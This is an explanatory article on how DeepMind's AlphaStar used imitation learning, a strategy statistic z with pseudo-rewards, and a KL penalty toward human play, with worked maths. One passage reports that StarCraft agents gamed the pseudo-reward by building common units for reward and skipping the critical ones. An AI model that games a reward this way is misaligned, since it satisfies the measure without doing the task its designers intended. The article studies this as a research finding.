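With one error per thousand decisions, this comes to about 19 bad decisions in a 200-move game of Go and 368 in a StarCraft game of 1,000 decisions. The StarCraft game is five times as long but has nearly twenty times as many bad decisions. Both figures are below the T² ceilings of 40 and 1,000.

An error rate of one in a thousand is also very optimistic. The 2017 networks correctly predicted the type of a player's next action only 38% of the time. If every disagreement with the human were an unrecoverable error, an agent with that accuracy would make one within the first few seconds.

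Most disagreements are harmless, however. Ordering a worker half a second late, or from a different base, hardly changes the game. The derivation also assumes an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, whereas two good players would often disagree. Ross and colleagues note that the T² limit is tight, meaning that imitation does this badly on some problems, but StarCraft may not be one of them.

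### Recovering from mistakes

Ross and colleagues also prove a more favourable result for tasks in which mistakes are easy to repair. Suppose a policy takes one wrong action and the expert then takes over. If the resulting damage is never more than u, the policy's extra damage over the whole task is at most uTε, which grows in proportion to the task's length. Leaving a worker idle does little damage because the player loses only a few minerals, but walking an army into an ambush can lose the game.

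This result holds only when ε is the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches, but ordinary imitation learning reduces errors only in the situations that people reached. To address this, Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, in which the policy plays, an expert labels the situations it reaches with the correct actions, and training continues on the old and new examples together. In their experiments, which included a kart-racing game and *Super Mario Bros.*, DAgger did better than earlier methods.

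The anonymous players in DeepMind's replays could not label new situations. But if Irpan's guess about varied replays is right, the games already contained many of the examples DAgger would have to collect.

The October dataset was narrower than Irpan's description of it as covering players of every level, but it still ranged from 3,500 MMR to professional play and included losing games. Mathieu and colleagues found that agents trained only on the best players' games did worse, which fits Irpan's explanation. However, there were also about 43 times fewer of these games, and they attribute the drop to the smaller number. A fair test would compare the expert games with an equally small sample of games at all levels.

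Another of their experiments suggests that the problem Irpan worried about does exist in StarCraft, even if it is not fatal. They trained one network with an LSTM, a form of memory that AlphaStar also used, and one without memory. The network with the LSTM was better at predicting human actions, but it beat the bot in only 70% of games, while the network without memory won 84%. This is possibly because a network with memory can predict a player's next click from the previous ones, which works well on human replays but less well in the agent's own games, where the earlier clicks may already have been wrong.

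### A later challenge to the T² argument

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, question whether long tasks are inherently so hard to imitate. They found that the usual analysis is too pessimistic about policies trained on log-probabilities, as AlphaStar's was. In the simplest case, an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, their limit on the average shortfall in reward is proportional to

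$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where n is the number of recorded games, R is the range of the total reward, and |Π| is the number of policies that the learner could choose from. The length of the game does not appear.

The result depends partly on how reward is counted. A T² limit arises when every decision can earn or lose a point, so more is at stake in longer tasks. In StarCraft the total reward lies between −1 and +1 however long the game lasts. Longer games also contain more evidence of mistakes. A policy that errs once in a thousand decisions will usually disagree with the expert at least once in a game of 1,000 decisions, and the loss adds up over the whole game, so training can detect the error. This works only if the same network makes all the decisions, as in AlphaStar. If each moment of the game had its own policy, a longer game would add more to learn as well as more evidence.

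Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, varying the length of the task. The imitators did as well on long tasks as on short ones, and slightly better on long ones in the Atari game. When experts act with some randomness, which is closer to how humans play, the limit also depends on how much the outcomes vary.

According to the theory, the length of StarCraft games is not by itself a reason to expect imitation to fail. But the theory does not predict AlphaStar's rating. It assumes that one of the available policies matches the expert exactly, which may not be possible for a network that has to imitate thousands of different people. For a network with 139 million parameters, log|Π| is also so large that the formula gives no useful number. The agent rated near the bottom of the range of the players it imitated, which is compatible with the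 theory because a policy can fall well short of its experts without failing completely.

### Variety as the aim

Vinyals and colleagues write that their primary goal at this stage was a diverse policy, which they needed both as a starting point for reinforcement learning and to keep the agents exploring different strategies. Strength was secondary, and DeepMind could have tried to get a stronger player out of the replays. During development, the team also used the supervised agents' win rates to choose the components of AlphaStar's network, which was quicker than running a league for every candidate design.

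Choi's example of a strategy that an agent would be unlikely to find without human games is attacking with the Banshee, a Terran aircraft that can become invisible. To use it well, a player has to scout the opponent's defences, put up a series of buildings, produce the aircraft, research the cloaking technology, and then strike and retreat at the right moments. Leaving out any step makes the plan worse than not trying it. As in the earlier example of ground units and aircraft, reinforcement learning needs a policy that sometimes carries out the whole plan, and a stronger policy with only one style of play might never do so.

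Fine-tuning could have worked against this aim, because it concentrated the policy on a small number of expert games. Vinyals and colleagues report that the fine-tuned agents could still build every unit in the game and played noticeably differently from one game to the next. They support this with a chart of the units the Protoss agent built in games against itself. The chart is good evidence of a wide repertoire, though an agent can build a unit without knowing the strategy that makes it useful.

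The policy's memory helps it follow a plan. Few players build the structures needed for Banshees, but those who do usually go on to build Banshees, so an agent that happens to take the first steps becomes much more likely to take the next ones. The agent still starts a plan by chance, and a rare strategy may appear only once in hundreds of games. DeepMind used the statistic z to choose the strategy directly.

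## 2019: Conditioning the agent on build orders and unit statistics

The supervised policy contains many human strategies, but a reward for winning does little to keep them there. Suppose an agent's ground attack wins 55% of games against its current opponents and its air attack wins 50%. If the agent attacks on the ground with probability p, its overall win rate is

$$0.55\,p+0.50\,(1-p)=0.50+0.05\,p$$

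which is highest when p is 1. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes p upwards, even though the air attack wins every second game, and the agent may forget how to attack by air before it needs to do so again.

Imitation alone preserves the strategies but gives no control over which of them the agent plays. To add this control, DeepMind summarised the strategy of a human game in a statistic, z, and gave it to the policy as an extra input. The team could then assign the agent a strategy at the start of a game and reward it for following that strategy.

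### What z records

DeepMind extracted z from a replay in two parts, the build order and the cumulative statistics. Vinyals and colleagues define the build order as the first 20 units and buildings that the player constructed. The cumulative statistics record which units, buildings, effects and upgrades were present during the game. Upgrades are improvements that a player researches, and effects are temporary features of the map, such as a storm that damages everything beneath it.

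Two games with the same z can look quite different. The build order covers only the opening, while the cumulative statistics cover the whole game but leave out order and quantity. A game with one Banshee has the same entry for Banshees as a game with twenty. Neither part of z records when the player attacked, how the fighting went or what the opponent was doing.

*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt much of AlphaStar's method at the Chinese company Tencent, for the Zerg race only and with far less computing power. Its z also includes the location of each item in the build order. Location can matter a great deal, because building a defensive turret at home is a different strategy from building one beside the enemy's base.

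In their version, each of the 20 positions in the build order has 62 possible entries, which gives about 7 × 10^35 possible orders. Almost all of these would be useless or impossible, since most buildings require others first. An order taken from a human game is at least possible, because a player carried it out.

### Using z during imitation

During imitation, the network received the z of the game it was learning from. David Choi of DeepMind notes in his thesis that z could formally count as part of the agent's first observation. Unlike an ordinary observation, this z contains information about the future. If it includes Banshees and the player has just finished a factory, the next building is quite likely to be a starport, which produces aircraft, so training raises the probability of a starport.

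When the agent plays its own games, the units and buildings listed in z have not been built yet, so the same input works as an instruction. Given a z that includes Banshees, the agent tends to build a starport, because the human players whose games had such a z built one.

In 10% of cases, DeepMind set z to zero during imitation, so the network had to predict the human's action from the game alone. The same network thus learned one policy that depends on z, π(a | s, z), and another that does not, π(a | s). If it learned both perfectly, they would be related by

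$$\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_z P(z\mid s)\,\pi(a\mid s,z)$$

where P(z | s) is the share of players in situation s whose games had the statistic z. Suppose that a tenth of the Terran players in some situation go on to use Banshees, and that 60% of these players build a starport next, compared with 5% of the others. With a Banshee z, the policy builds a starport with probability 0.6. With z set to zero, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.105.

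These omissions let the same agent either follow an assigned strategy or choose its own. Without them, the network would not have been trained on a z of all zeros, and its response to one would have been hard to predict.

Assigning the agent a strategy does not necessarily make it weaker. Han and colleagues' supervised agent beat the elite bot in 90% of games both with z set to zero and with z drawn from 174 human examples. But the bot is a weak opponent, so even an unsuitable plan might beat it.

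Because z describes a finished game in which the player adapted to an opponent, it partly reflects what that opponent did. A player may have built anti-air defences because enemy aircraft appeared. If DeepMind gives the resulting z to an agent whose opponent has no aircraft, the defences are wasted. Imitation alone cannot teach the agent that this z does not suit the game, but reinforcement learning can at least penalise a loss.

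### One conditioned policy or several separate ones

In *Learning a Behavioral Repertoire from Demonstrations*, Justesen, González Duque and colleagues (2019) compared two ways to learn several strategies from replays. The simpler way is to sort the replays by strategy and train a separate policy on each group. The other is to train a single policy that receives a description of the desired behaviour. The researchers used 7,777 replays of Terran against Zerg and trained their networks to choose only what to build or research next. A simple scripted bot did the rest, including all the fighting.

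Justesen and colleagues described each game by the proportions of 15 types of army unit that the Terran player produced. They compressed these 15 numbers into two coordinates, which placed each replay on a map of strategies where similar armies lie close together. The conditioned policy received the two coordinates along with the state of the game, and the experimenters could change its strategy by changing the coordinates.

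The researchers tested four points, each at the centre of a cluster of similar replays. Each policy played 100 games against StarCraft II's easy Zerg bot. The policy trained by ordinary imitation, without a description, won 41 games.

| Armies in the cluster | Replays in the cluster | Wins, separate policy | Wins, conditioned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast vehicles, early attacks | 189 | 3 | 27 |
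| Marines only | 74 | 7 | 76 |
| Marines and siege tanks | 149 | 18 | 47 |
| Mixed, with fewer marines | 97 | 0 | 16 |

The conditioned policy won more games than the separate policy in every row. Justesen and colleagues suspect that the separate policies had too few replays to learn how to handle unfamiliar situations. The conditioned policy learned the common parts of the game from all the replays and needed the description only for the differences. In later experiments by Mathieu and colleagues, training on a small set of expert replays also produced weaker agents than training on all the replays, which fits this explanation.

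The separate policies did follow their strategies more closely in three of the four cases. But a policy can follow a strategy closely without playing it well. With the marine strategy, both policies built almost nothing but marines, but the separate policy built about 19 per game and the conditioned policy about 81.

Adding the description barely improved the network's predictions of human choices, raising accuracy from 48.1% to 48.2%. Yet changing the two coordinates moved the number of wins from 16 to 76, an effect that a test of prediction alone would have missed. Most of this range probably reflects how well each strategy suited a crude bot fighting an easy opponent, so it does not show that massed marines are a strong strategy in general.

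Justesen and colleagues also had a simple algorithm choose among the four descriptions between games, based on earlier results. It settled mainly on marines, and the agent won 61 of 100 games. This adjusted the strategy without retraining the network, so the network didn't get better at any of the strategies. AlphaStar's z is more detailed than these descriptions, and DeepMind combined it with reinforcement learning, which could also improve how the agent played each strategy.

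### Pseudo-rewards for following a human game

During reinforcement learning, the main agents played some games with a z drawn at random from human data and others with z set to zero. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, a 2023 paper by Huang, Wu and colleagues on a later Tencent agent, says that AlphaStar's exploiters always trained without z.

When the agent is given a z drawn from a human game, it no longer has to start a rare strategy by chance. It attempts the strategy from the first building, and reinforcement learning can improve the strategy over many games.

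With the win-loss reward alone, the agent would still learn to ignore any z that led to losses. DeepMind therefore added pseudo-rewards that depended on how closely the agent's game matched z. In January, it had given some agents a hand-written bonus, such as extra reward for winning with a disruptor. The October pseudo-rewards were based on thousands of human examples instead, so nobody had to write a bonus for each strategy.

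DeepMind compared build orders using edit distance, the smallest number of single-item insertions, removals or replacements needed to turn one sequence into another. The following example uses build orders of six items instead of 20.

| Position | Human game | Agent's game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supply depot | Supply depot |
| 2 | Barracks | Barracks |
| 3 | Refinery | Barracks |
| 4 | Factory | Refinery |
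| 5 | Starport | Factory |
| 6 | Banshee | Starport |

The agent built one barracks too many and did not build the Banshee. Removing the second barracks and adding a Banshee at the end turns its build order into the human's, so the edit distance is 2. Comparing the lists position by position would give 4, because the extra barracks shifts everything after it by one place. Edit distance is the fairer measure here, since the agent made the right buildings in nearly the right order.

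For the cumulative statistics, DeepMind used Hamming distance, which Yekun defines in code as the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. Suppose the entries stand for marines, siege tanks, Banshees, Vikings (another aircraft), the upgrade that makes Banshees invisible, and an upgrade for marines. A 1 means that the item appeared during the game:

$$\text{human}=(1,0,1,0,1,0),\qquad \text{agent}=(1,1,1,0,0,0)$$

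The agent built siege tanks that the human did not, and it skipped the human's invisibility research, so the Hamming distance is 2. A smaller distance earns the agent more pseudo-reward. Han and colleagues used Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between entries and equals the Hamming distance for vectors of zeros and ones.

Both distances weight all mistakes equally. In the example, the missing upgrade counts as much as the unnecessary tanks, although the attack depends on the Banshees being invisible. Huang and colleagues found that agents exploited this weakness. When a strategy was hard to carry out, the agents tended to produce its common military units for the reward and leave out the critical ones.

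For some of their own agents, Huang and colleagues changed the rule so that items earned reward only up to the first mistake. The agent in the example would then get credit for the supply depot and the first barracks, but not for the correct buildings after the extra barracks. They also added a loss term that raised the probability of building the missing item, here the refinery.

### Balancing imitation and winning

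Each type of pseudo-reward was active with a probability of 25%. If the build order and the cumulative statistics were separate types, switched on independently, neither would have been active in 56% of games. Vinyals and colleagues do not explain the choice of 25%, but it let the agent depart from a human plan that loses. A large pseudo-reward that was always active could have produced agents that copied openings without learning which ones worked.

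DeepMind also trained a separate value function for each pseudo-reward, so that training could measure how each reward differed from its prediction before combining the differences in the weighted overall loss. For example, if the agent follows the build order exactly but loses a game it was expected to win, the result is worse than predicted, while the match with the build order may be better than predicted. A single prediction of the total reward would mix these differences, and it would also have to allow for pseudo-rewards that are absent from most games.

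Unlike the result of the game, the build-order reward can also credit the agent's early decisions separately from what happens later, because the agent makes its first 20 units and buildings long before the game ends. An opening that matches z can earn pseudo-reward even if the agent then loses a battle.

### Whether trained agents continue to follow z

An agent given a z may not play the corresponding strategy. Huang and colleagues measured the gap between the assigned build order and the one the agent carried out, because a poor result with some z could mean either that the strategy was bad or that the agent had failed to execute it.

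Han and colleagues found that z lost influence as reinforcement learning went on. They had copied AlphaStar's pseudo-rewards, including the 25% probability, but within five days of training their league had very little variety in strategy. They attributed this to insufficient exploration and to games between two Zerg players offering fewer chances to discover new strategies. To restore variety, they fine-tuned six copies of the supervised agent on replays that featured particular units or tactics, then started new exploiters from these copies.

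Han and colleagues' result shows that z and its pseudo-rewards are not always enough to preserve variety. It is weaker evidence about AlphaStar, whose league included all three races and used much more computing power. A larger league contains more kinds of opponents, and a strategy that fails against some may be useful against others. Han and colleagues also applied their KL penalty only during the first four minutes of each game, whereas Vinyals and colleagues describe AlphaStar's penalty as continual.

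### Evidence of variety in AlphaStar

Vinyals and colleagues report that the supervised agent could build every unit in the game, but they don't report this for the agents trained with reinforcement learning. For those, they published a chart of the units that the Protoss agents built over the 44 days of the league. The mix of units changed throughout training, which they interpret as a diverse strategic progression.

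The chart shows averages, so it cannot show how much a single agent varied its play from game to game. An agent that builds ten aircraft in half its games and none in the other half has the same average as one that always builds five. An agent could also change its usual army every few days and still play only one strategy at any given time.

The exploiters changed armies faster than the main agents, even though they had no z to follow. DeepMind periodically reset them to the supervised policy, from which they could develop in a new direction. Some of the league's variety therefore came from restarting with human play. The KL penalty, DeepMind's second means of preserving variety, was also active, and the chart does not show how much each contributed.

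The 17 validation agents that DeepMind trained to test the league give more direct evidence that z can determine a strategy. Each had z fixed to a hand-picked strategy, such as early flying units or a cannon rush, in which a Protoss player builds gun turrets near the enemy's base. DeepMind trained these agents without exploiters and kept them out of the league, so the main agents never trained against them. It later included them among the opponents for its ablations.

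As training progressed, the main agents beat a growing share of the validation agents, where beating one meant winning more than 80 of 160 games. The published chart's caption states the reverse, but the axis label and the paper's text both show that the main agents improved. The threshold is fairly low, since a main agent that won 55% of its games against a rush would still be quite vulnerable to it.

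Games against people suggest that this kind of vulnerability remained. Huang and colleagues reviewed AlphaStar's published Battle.net replays and found that Grandmaster players had easily beaten it with uncommon strategies, including the cannon rush. They blame poor scouting, since a player who does not look for the cannons may notice them too late. Their evidence is a selection of games, without an overall win rate against such strategies. But a human can place and time the cannons in ways that a single validation agent may never have tried, so beating that agent is limited evidence of a good defence.

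### Playing on Battle.net without z

AlphaStar's supervised and final agents earned all their Battle.net ratings with z set to zero, so they received no build order at the start of a game and could choose their strategy in response to what they saw.

An assigned z could have been a handicap on Battle.net, because it commits the agent to a plan before the agent has seen its opponent. If z contains Banshees and the opponent has strong air defences, the agent has to choose between following z and playing well. During training, such games are useful even when the agent loses, because they keep it practising a range of strategies.

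The Grandmaster ratings are therefore not the result of replaying stored human openings. Human strategies could still affect the agent's play, because it used the same network with and without z. When it chose to build Banshees on its own, it could use what it had learned in games where z included Banshees. In DeepMind's ablation, adding z also made the agent stronger, which suggests that practicing with z helped more than playing those games without it would have.

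The ratings do not measure how well the agents would have played with an assigned strategy, or how many strategies they used when free to choose. An agent could follow hundreds of different examples of z in training and still mostly use a few openings when z is zero. Its opponents on Battle.net would then have seen only some of the strategies it could play.

### Limits of a hand-designed statistic

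Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that choosing what to put into z required knowledge of StarCraft. The general method, which conditions a policy on a summary of a human example and rewards it for matching that summary, could work for other tasks, but someone has to decide what distinguishes one strategy from another. In StarCraft, openings and army composition are obvious candidates, and players already discuss the game in those terms. A statistic chosen for another task might leave out the differences that matter most.

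z can preserve only the kinds of variety that it records. Two players may have the same opening and use the same units, but one attacks constantly in small groups while the other waits for a single large battle. Both games produce the same z, so the pseudo-rewards give an agent no reason to keep both styles.

The examples also come only from strategies that people already played. An agent can still find better ways to fight with familiar units, or depart from z when the pseudo-rewards are inactive. The team could write a z that matches no human game, but the supervised policy would have no examples of how to carry it out. The pseudo-rewards therefore help an agent explore the range of human strategies much more thoroughly than strategies outside it.

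## 2019: The KL penalty toward the supervised policy

The KL penalty applied more generally than the pseudo-rewards for following z, which only the main agents received, and only in some of their games. Vinyals and colleagues write that agents receive the penalty whenever their action probabilities differ from those of the supervised policy, and that training continually minimises the difference.

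They give two reasons for using human data during reinforcement learning, exploration and "robust behaviour against likely human play". The second matters because an agent in a league never plays against a person. David Choi of DeepMind explains in his thesis that strategies developed without human contact may be irrelevant against human opponents. For example, if no agent in the league ever built invisible Banshees, no agent would get any practice at detecting them. Because the penalty keeps every agent somewhat close to human play, each agent also trains against opponents that play somewhat like humans. In its October announcement, DeepMind added that imitation techniques, including distillation, had prevented AlphaStar from forgetting during training.

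### The terms of the loss

Vinyals and colleagues describe AlphaStar's loss in words, as a weighted sum of several terms. In symbols, it is

$$L=\sum_i\left(u_i\,L_i^{\text{policy}}+v_i\,L_i^{\text{value}}\right)+b\,D(\pi,p)-h\,H(\pi)$$

Here π is the learning policy and p is the frozen supervised policy. The sum runs over the rewards, which are the game result and the pseudo-rewards for matching z. D is the KL divergence between the two policies, H is the entropy of the learning policy, and u, v, b and h are weights. Training adjusts the network to reduce L.

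The policy terms reinforce actions that led to better results than the value function predicted, and the value terms train those predictions. AlphaStar combines two policy updates, V-trace and the upgoing policy update (UPGO). V-trace corrects for the fact that a slightly older version of the agent played the game. UPGO reduces the problem of penalizing good moves for a later loss. It follows the actual game while the agent's actions are at least as good as expected, then replaces the rest of the game with the value function's prediction at the first action that looks worse. An agent that defends well and then walks its army into an ambush can still learn from the defence.

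The entropy term rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many actions. It is closely related to the KL penalty. If there are N possible actions and u is the policy that chooses among them uniformly at random, then

$$H(\pi)=\ln N-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,u)$$

An entropy bonus is therefore a KL penalty toward random play. The 2017 agents had this term but no penalty toward human play. The KL penalty toward the supervised policy also encourages variety, but it favours the different actions that people take in the same situation.

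The entropy bonus and the KL penalty can work against each other. In the earlier example of workers and attacks, the bonus is largest when the agent chooses each half the time, but the penalty is zero only when the agent matches the human probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

The KL penalty gives separate information about every decision, so it is a much less noisy training signal than the single result of the game, but it doesn't show which actions lead to a win.

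### Where training makes the comparison

Training compares the agent's policy with the supervised policy in situations from games played by a recent copy of the agent. According to Vinyals and colleagues, each agent's experience is used to update its policy by reinforcement learning "combined with a KL loss towards the supervised agent". The copy can lag behind the current agent because the machines that play the games fetch new parameters every ten seconds, and the learning machine uses each batch of experience twice.

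This arrangement resembles DAgger, but the labels come from a frozen network instead of an expert, so they are less reliable in positions unlike any in the replays.

The supervised policy's predictions also depend on the whole history of the game, including the agent's own earlier actions. If the agent has just built two starports, the supervised policy gives aircraft a high probability, because players who build two starports usually build aircraft next. The penalty then favours building aircraft, even if few players would have built the starports. The penalty therefore discourages an unusual strategy mainly at the decisions where the agent departs from common human play, and much less once it is following a plan that some humans followed.

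If the frozen policy receives the same z as the agent, the penalty also encourages the agent to follow its assigned strategy, even in games without a pseudo-reward.

No program could add up a divergence over 10^26 possible actions at every step, but it can compare the parts of an action separately. Vinyals and colleagues describe this calculation for the imitation stage. For an action made up of a type and a target, the full divergence with the supervised policy in first place is

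$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)=\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{type}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{type}})+\sum_{\text{type}}p(\text{type})\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{target}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{target}})$$

where the target probabilities depend on the type. In the example of workers and attacks, where the human probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and the agent's are equal, the divergence for the action type is 0.368. When the supervised policy attacks, it targets the enemy's army 80% of the time and the enemy's workers 20% of the time, while the agent again splits evenly. That adds a divergence of 0.193 for the target of an attack. If the two policies train workers in the same way, the total is 0.368 + 0.1 × 0.193, or 0.387.

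In practice, it is easier to compare targets only for the action types the agent chose. The agent attacks half the time, so the average becomes 0.368 + 0.5 × 0.193, or 0.464. This version of the penalty puts more weight on how the agent carries out actions it chooses often, and less on how it would carry out those it has nearly stopped choosing.

### Starting from human play and staying near it

Every agent began with the supervised policy's parameters, which determined what it tried first but added nothing to the loss. This starting point can have a lasting effect, because an agent has to try a strategy before it can improve it. But without a penalty, the best policy uses only the strategy that wins most often, however rarely the agent used it at first. Nothing in the loss would bring the policy back toward human play once reinforcement learning had moved it away.

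The penalty keeps the supervised policy in the training objective, so the best policy under that objective depends on what humans did, however long training lasts. This was important for the main agents, which trained for 44 days without restarting. At the speed of about 50,000 steps a second that Vinyals and colleagues report, each main agent trained on around 190 billion steps. In its ablation, DeepMind tested the effects of the starting parameters and the penalty separately.

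DeepMind describes a vicious circle in which an agent that neglects a strategy gets worse at it for lack of practice, and so has even less reason to use it. A penalty can break this circle if it keeps the agent playing neglected strategies often enough, which depends on the penalty's weight and on the order of the two policies in the KL divergence.

### The order and weight of AlphaStar's penalty

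The article in *Nature* doesn't specify the order of the two policies in the KL divergence. Vinyals and colleagues write that they minimise the divergence "between the supervised and current policy", which could mean either order. Their word order is weak evidence of the order in the calculation. In describing the imitation stage, they name the policy's output before the human actions, but the human actions have to come first in that calculation for the loss to be finite.

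For the penalty, the AlphaStar article cites *Policy Distillation* and *Actor-Mimic*, which both put the teacher's probabilities first in the KL divergence. Kickstarting, a method Wojciech Czarnecki had worked on before AlphaStar, did the same. This makes it more likely that AlphaStar's penalty was KL(p‖π), with the supervised policy p first, but the article does not confirm it.

The article also gives no value for the weight b and does not specify whether the penalty was the same throughout a game. It does not mention any extra penalty on the choice of action type early in the game, which would have kept openings closer to human ones. Vinyals and colleagues refer readers to supplementary pseudocode and a separate file for the details of the algorithm and its settings.

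### The best policy under each order

The effect of the order is easiest to see in a single choice with a fixed expected reward R(a) for each action. With the learning policy first, training maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)R(a)-b\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)}$$

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another brings no gain, so the derivative has the same value for every action:

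$$R(a)-b\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)}-b=\text{constant}$$

Solving for π gives

$$\pi(a)\propto p(a)\,e^{R(a)/b}$$

The agent multiplies each human probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

With the supervised policy first, the only part of the penalty that training can change is −b Σ p(a) ln π(a). The condition at the maximum becomes

$$R(a)+b\,\frac{p(a)}{\pi(a)}=c$$

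and therefore

$$\pi(a)=\frac{b\,p(a)}{c-R(a)}$$

The constant c is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It must be larger than the highest reward, because otherwise some action would have a negative or infinite probability.

Take the agent that can fight with ground units or aircraft. Suppose the supervised policy chooses ground units with probability 0.9 and air units with probability 0.1, and that their expected rewards are 0.5 and 0.6. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, these rewards correspond to winning 75% and 80% of games. When b is 0.1 and the learning policy comes first, the weight of air play grows by a factor of e relative to ground play:

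$$\pi(\text{air})=\frac{0.1\,e}{0.9+0.1\,e}\approx0.23$$

With the supervised policy first, c comes to about 0.632, and

$$\pi(\text{air})=\frac{0.1\times0.1}{0.632-0.6}\approx0.32$$

using the unrounded value of c. At this weight, putting the supervised policy first actually allows a larger departure from human play. The comparison reverses as the penalty gets weaker.

| Weight b | Ground play, learning policy first | Ground play, supervised policy first |
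|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.890 |
| 0.1 | 0.768 | 0.684 |
| 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.089 |
| 0.001 | about 3 × 10^−43 | 0.009 |

With a strong penalty, both policies use ground units at close to the human rate of 0.9. At b = 0.01, an agent trained with the learning policy first in the KL divergence would use them in about one game in 2,450, too rarely to keep them in practice. With the supervised policy first, it would use them in about one game in eleven. Each further tenfold cut in b reduces ground play about tenfold with the supervised policy first, and practically eliminates it with the learning policy first.

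This is because KL(p‖π) contains the term −p(a) ln π(a), which grows without limit as the agent's probability of taking an action that humans take approaches zero. Under KL(π‖p), the penalty for giving up ground play completely is only b ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3b, which a small but reliable gain in reward can outweigh.

The order also affects how training proceeds before it reaches the best policy. The network computes a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities, and training changes the scores. For an action a, the three influences on its score are

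$$\begin{aligned}
\text{reward:}\quad &\pi(a)\,\bigl(R(a)-\bar R\bigr)\\
\text{learning policy first:}\quad &b\,\pi(a)\left(\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)-\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)}\right)\\
\text{supervised policy first:}\quad &b\,\bigl(p(a)-\pi(a)\bigr)
\end{aligned}$$

where R̄ is the agent's average reward. Suppose b is 0.01 and the agent has reduced ground play to one game in a thousand. The reward lowers the score of ground play by 0.0001. A penalty with the learning policy first raises it by 0.00009, so ground play keeps declining. With the supervised policy first, the penalty raises it by 0.009, about 90 times the effect of the reward. This influence does not fade when the action becomes rare, because it depends on the gap between the human probability and the agent's.

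This would help in a league, where the best strategy changes with the opponents. If the other agents learn to shoot down aircraft, an agent that still fights on the ground in one game out of eleven soon has evidence that ground play now works better. Those games also maintain its skill on the ground, so the evidence comes from competent play.

The example is much simpler than StarCraft. A real agent chooses between ground and air over many decisions, its rewards change as it practises, and one network makes all the decisions. The penalty also applies at each decision, while the reward for winning comes once per game. The values of b in the table therefore cannot be used to estimate the weight of AlphaStar's penalty.

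### New tactics under each order

A KL penalty can preserve human alternatives without preventing new behaviour. Suppose the supervised policy chooses a tactic only once in 10,000 cases, and the tactic has an expected reward of 0.9 against 0.5 for everything else. With b = 0.1 and the learning policy as the first argument of the KL divergence, the best policy uses the tactic about 0.5% of the time. With the supervised policy as the first argument, the best policy uses the tactic 75% of the time and ordinary human choices the other 25%.

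If AlphaStar's KL penalty put the supervised policy first, as the paper's references suggest, it kept play varied without ruling out strategies that people rarely used. It would also have done little to prevent inhuman behaviour that wins games. However, these figures describe the best policy, and the agent still has to find the tactic. An agent that starts from the supervised policy tries the tactic once in 10,000 opportunities, and it may never try one that needs several such choices in a row.

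Liu (2021) accepts in *Rethinking of AlphaStar* that the penalty makes training more stable, but argues that it prevents the agent from exploring. He based his analysis partly on AlphaStar's published games and partly on a small reproduction of the program, which *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* (2021) describes as based on DeepMind's paper and pseudocode.

His objection concerns a different kind of exploration from the one Vinyals and colleagues use the penalty to aid, so the two need not conflict. The penalty makes an agent more likely to try strategies that some humans play and less likely to try strategies that none do. How much is lost depends on how many good strategies no humans play, and on whether an agent without the penalty would find them.

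### What the penalty does not control

The penalty keeps the agent's action probabilities close to the supervised policy's, whether or not those actions lead to good outcomes. If the players in the replays often attacked too late, the penalty favours attacking too late, and only the reward trains the agent to attack earlier.

For the same reason, a consistent reward can outweigh the penalty. With the learning policy first, an action with reward R₂ and human probability p₂ becomes more likely than one with R₁ and p₁ when

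$$R_2-R_1>b\,\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

In the ground and air example, the logarithm is 2.2. With b = 0.1, air play has to be better by 0.22 to become the agent's main strategy, so a gap of 0.1 is not enough. With b = 0.01, it has to be better by only 0.022, which corresponds to winning about one extra game in 90. The penalty therefore discourages departures from human play but allows any that wins enough games. Researchers working on language models later studied what such a penalty can guarantee and how it fails under strong optimisation.

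Small departures also add up over a game. If KL(agent ‖ supervised) averages 0.01 per decision, it adds up to an average of 10 over a game of 1,000 decisions. The agent's typical game is then about 22,000 (e^10) times more probable under its own policy than under the supervised policy. An agent can therefore make choices that each look ordinary and still play games that the supervised policy would almost never produce. This helps explain how AlphaStar could improve by more than 2,000 MMR while training penalised every departure.

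Multi-step plans are vulnerable for a similar reason. Suppose a strategy depends on five distinctive choices, and reinforcement learning halves the probability of each. The whole plan becomes 32 times rarer than under the supervised policy, even though no single choice has become very rare. The pseudo-rewards for z complement the penalty because they depend on the agent's build order and units over the whole game.

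KL divergence measures differences in probability, which may have little to do with differences in the game. Vinyals and colleagues point out that distinct actions in StarCraft can lead to similar or even identical behaviour. Suppose either of two identical workers standing side by side could put up a building. If the supervised policy picks each half the time and the agent picks the left one 99% of the time, the divergence is 0.64 with the agent's policy first and 1.61 with the supervised policy first. The penalty is larger for this harmless preference than for a change of strategy in which the agent attacks half the time where the supervised policy attacks a tenth of the time, which gives divergences of 0.51 and 0.37.

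### Unused advantages of the interface

*Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (Opanowicz, 2021) compares the interfaces that programs can use to play StarCraft II. Two offer only the commands available to a person. The "raw" interface, which AlphaStar used, lets a program select any group of its units anywhere on the map in one command, which a human player cannot easily do.

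DeepMind added a virtual camera to make the game more like the one people play. The agent could fully see enemy units only inside the camera's view, and some actions, such as placing buildings, worked only there. But it could still select its own units anywhere. People can do this less flexibly, by assigning units to numbered control groups in advance. The agent could also target places outside the camera's view more precisely than a human can, but it was less precise than a human inside the view, because it chose every target from a 256 × 256 grid covering the whole map.

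Vinyals and colleagues write that in practice the agent did not seem to exploit these extra abilities, "because of the human prior". This is plausible, since people mostly give orders to units they can see, so the supervised policy rarely combined units from distant parts of the map. The agents started from that policy's parameters, and training penalized them for departing from it.

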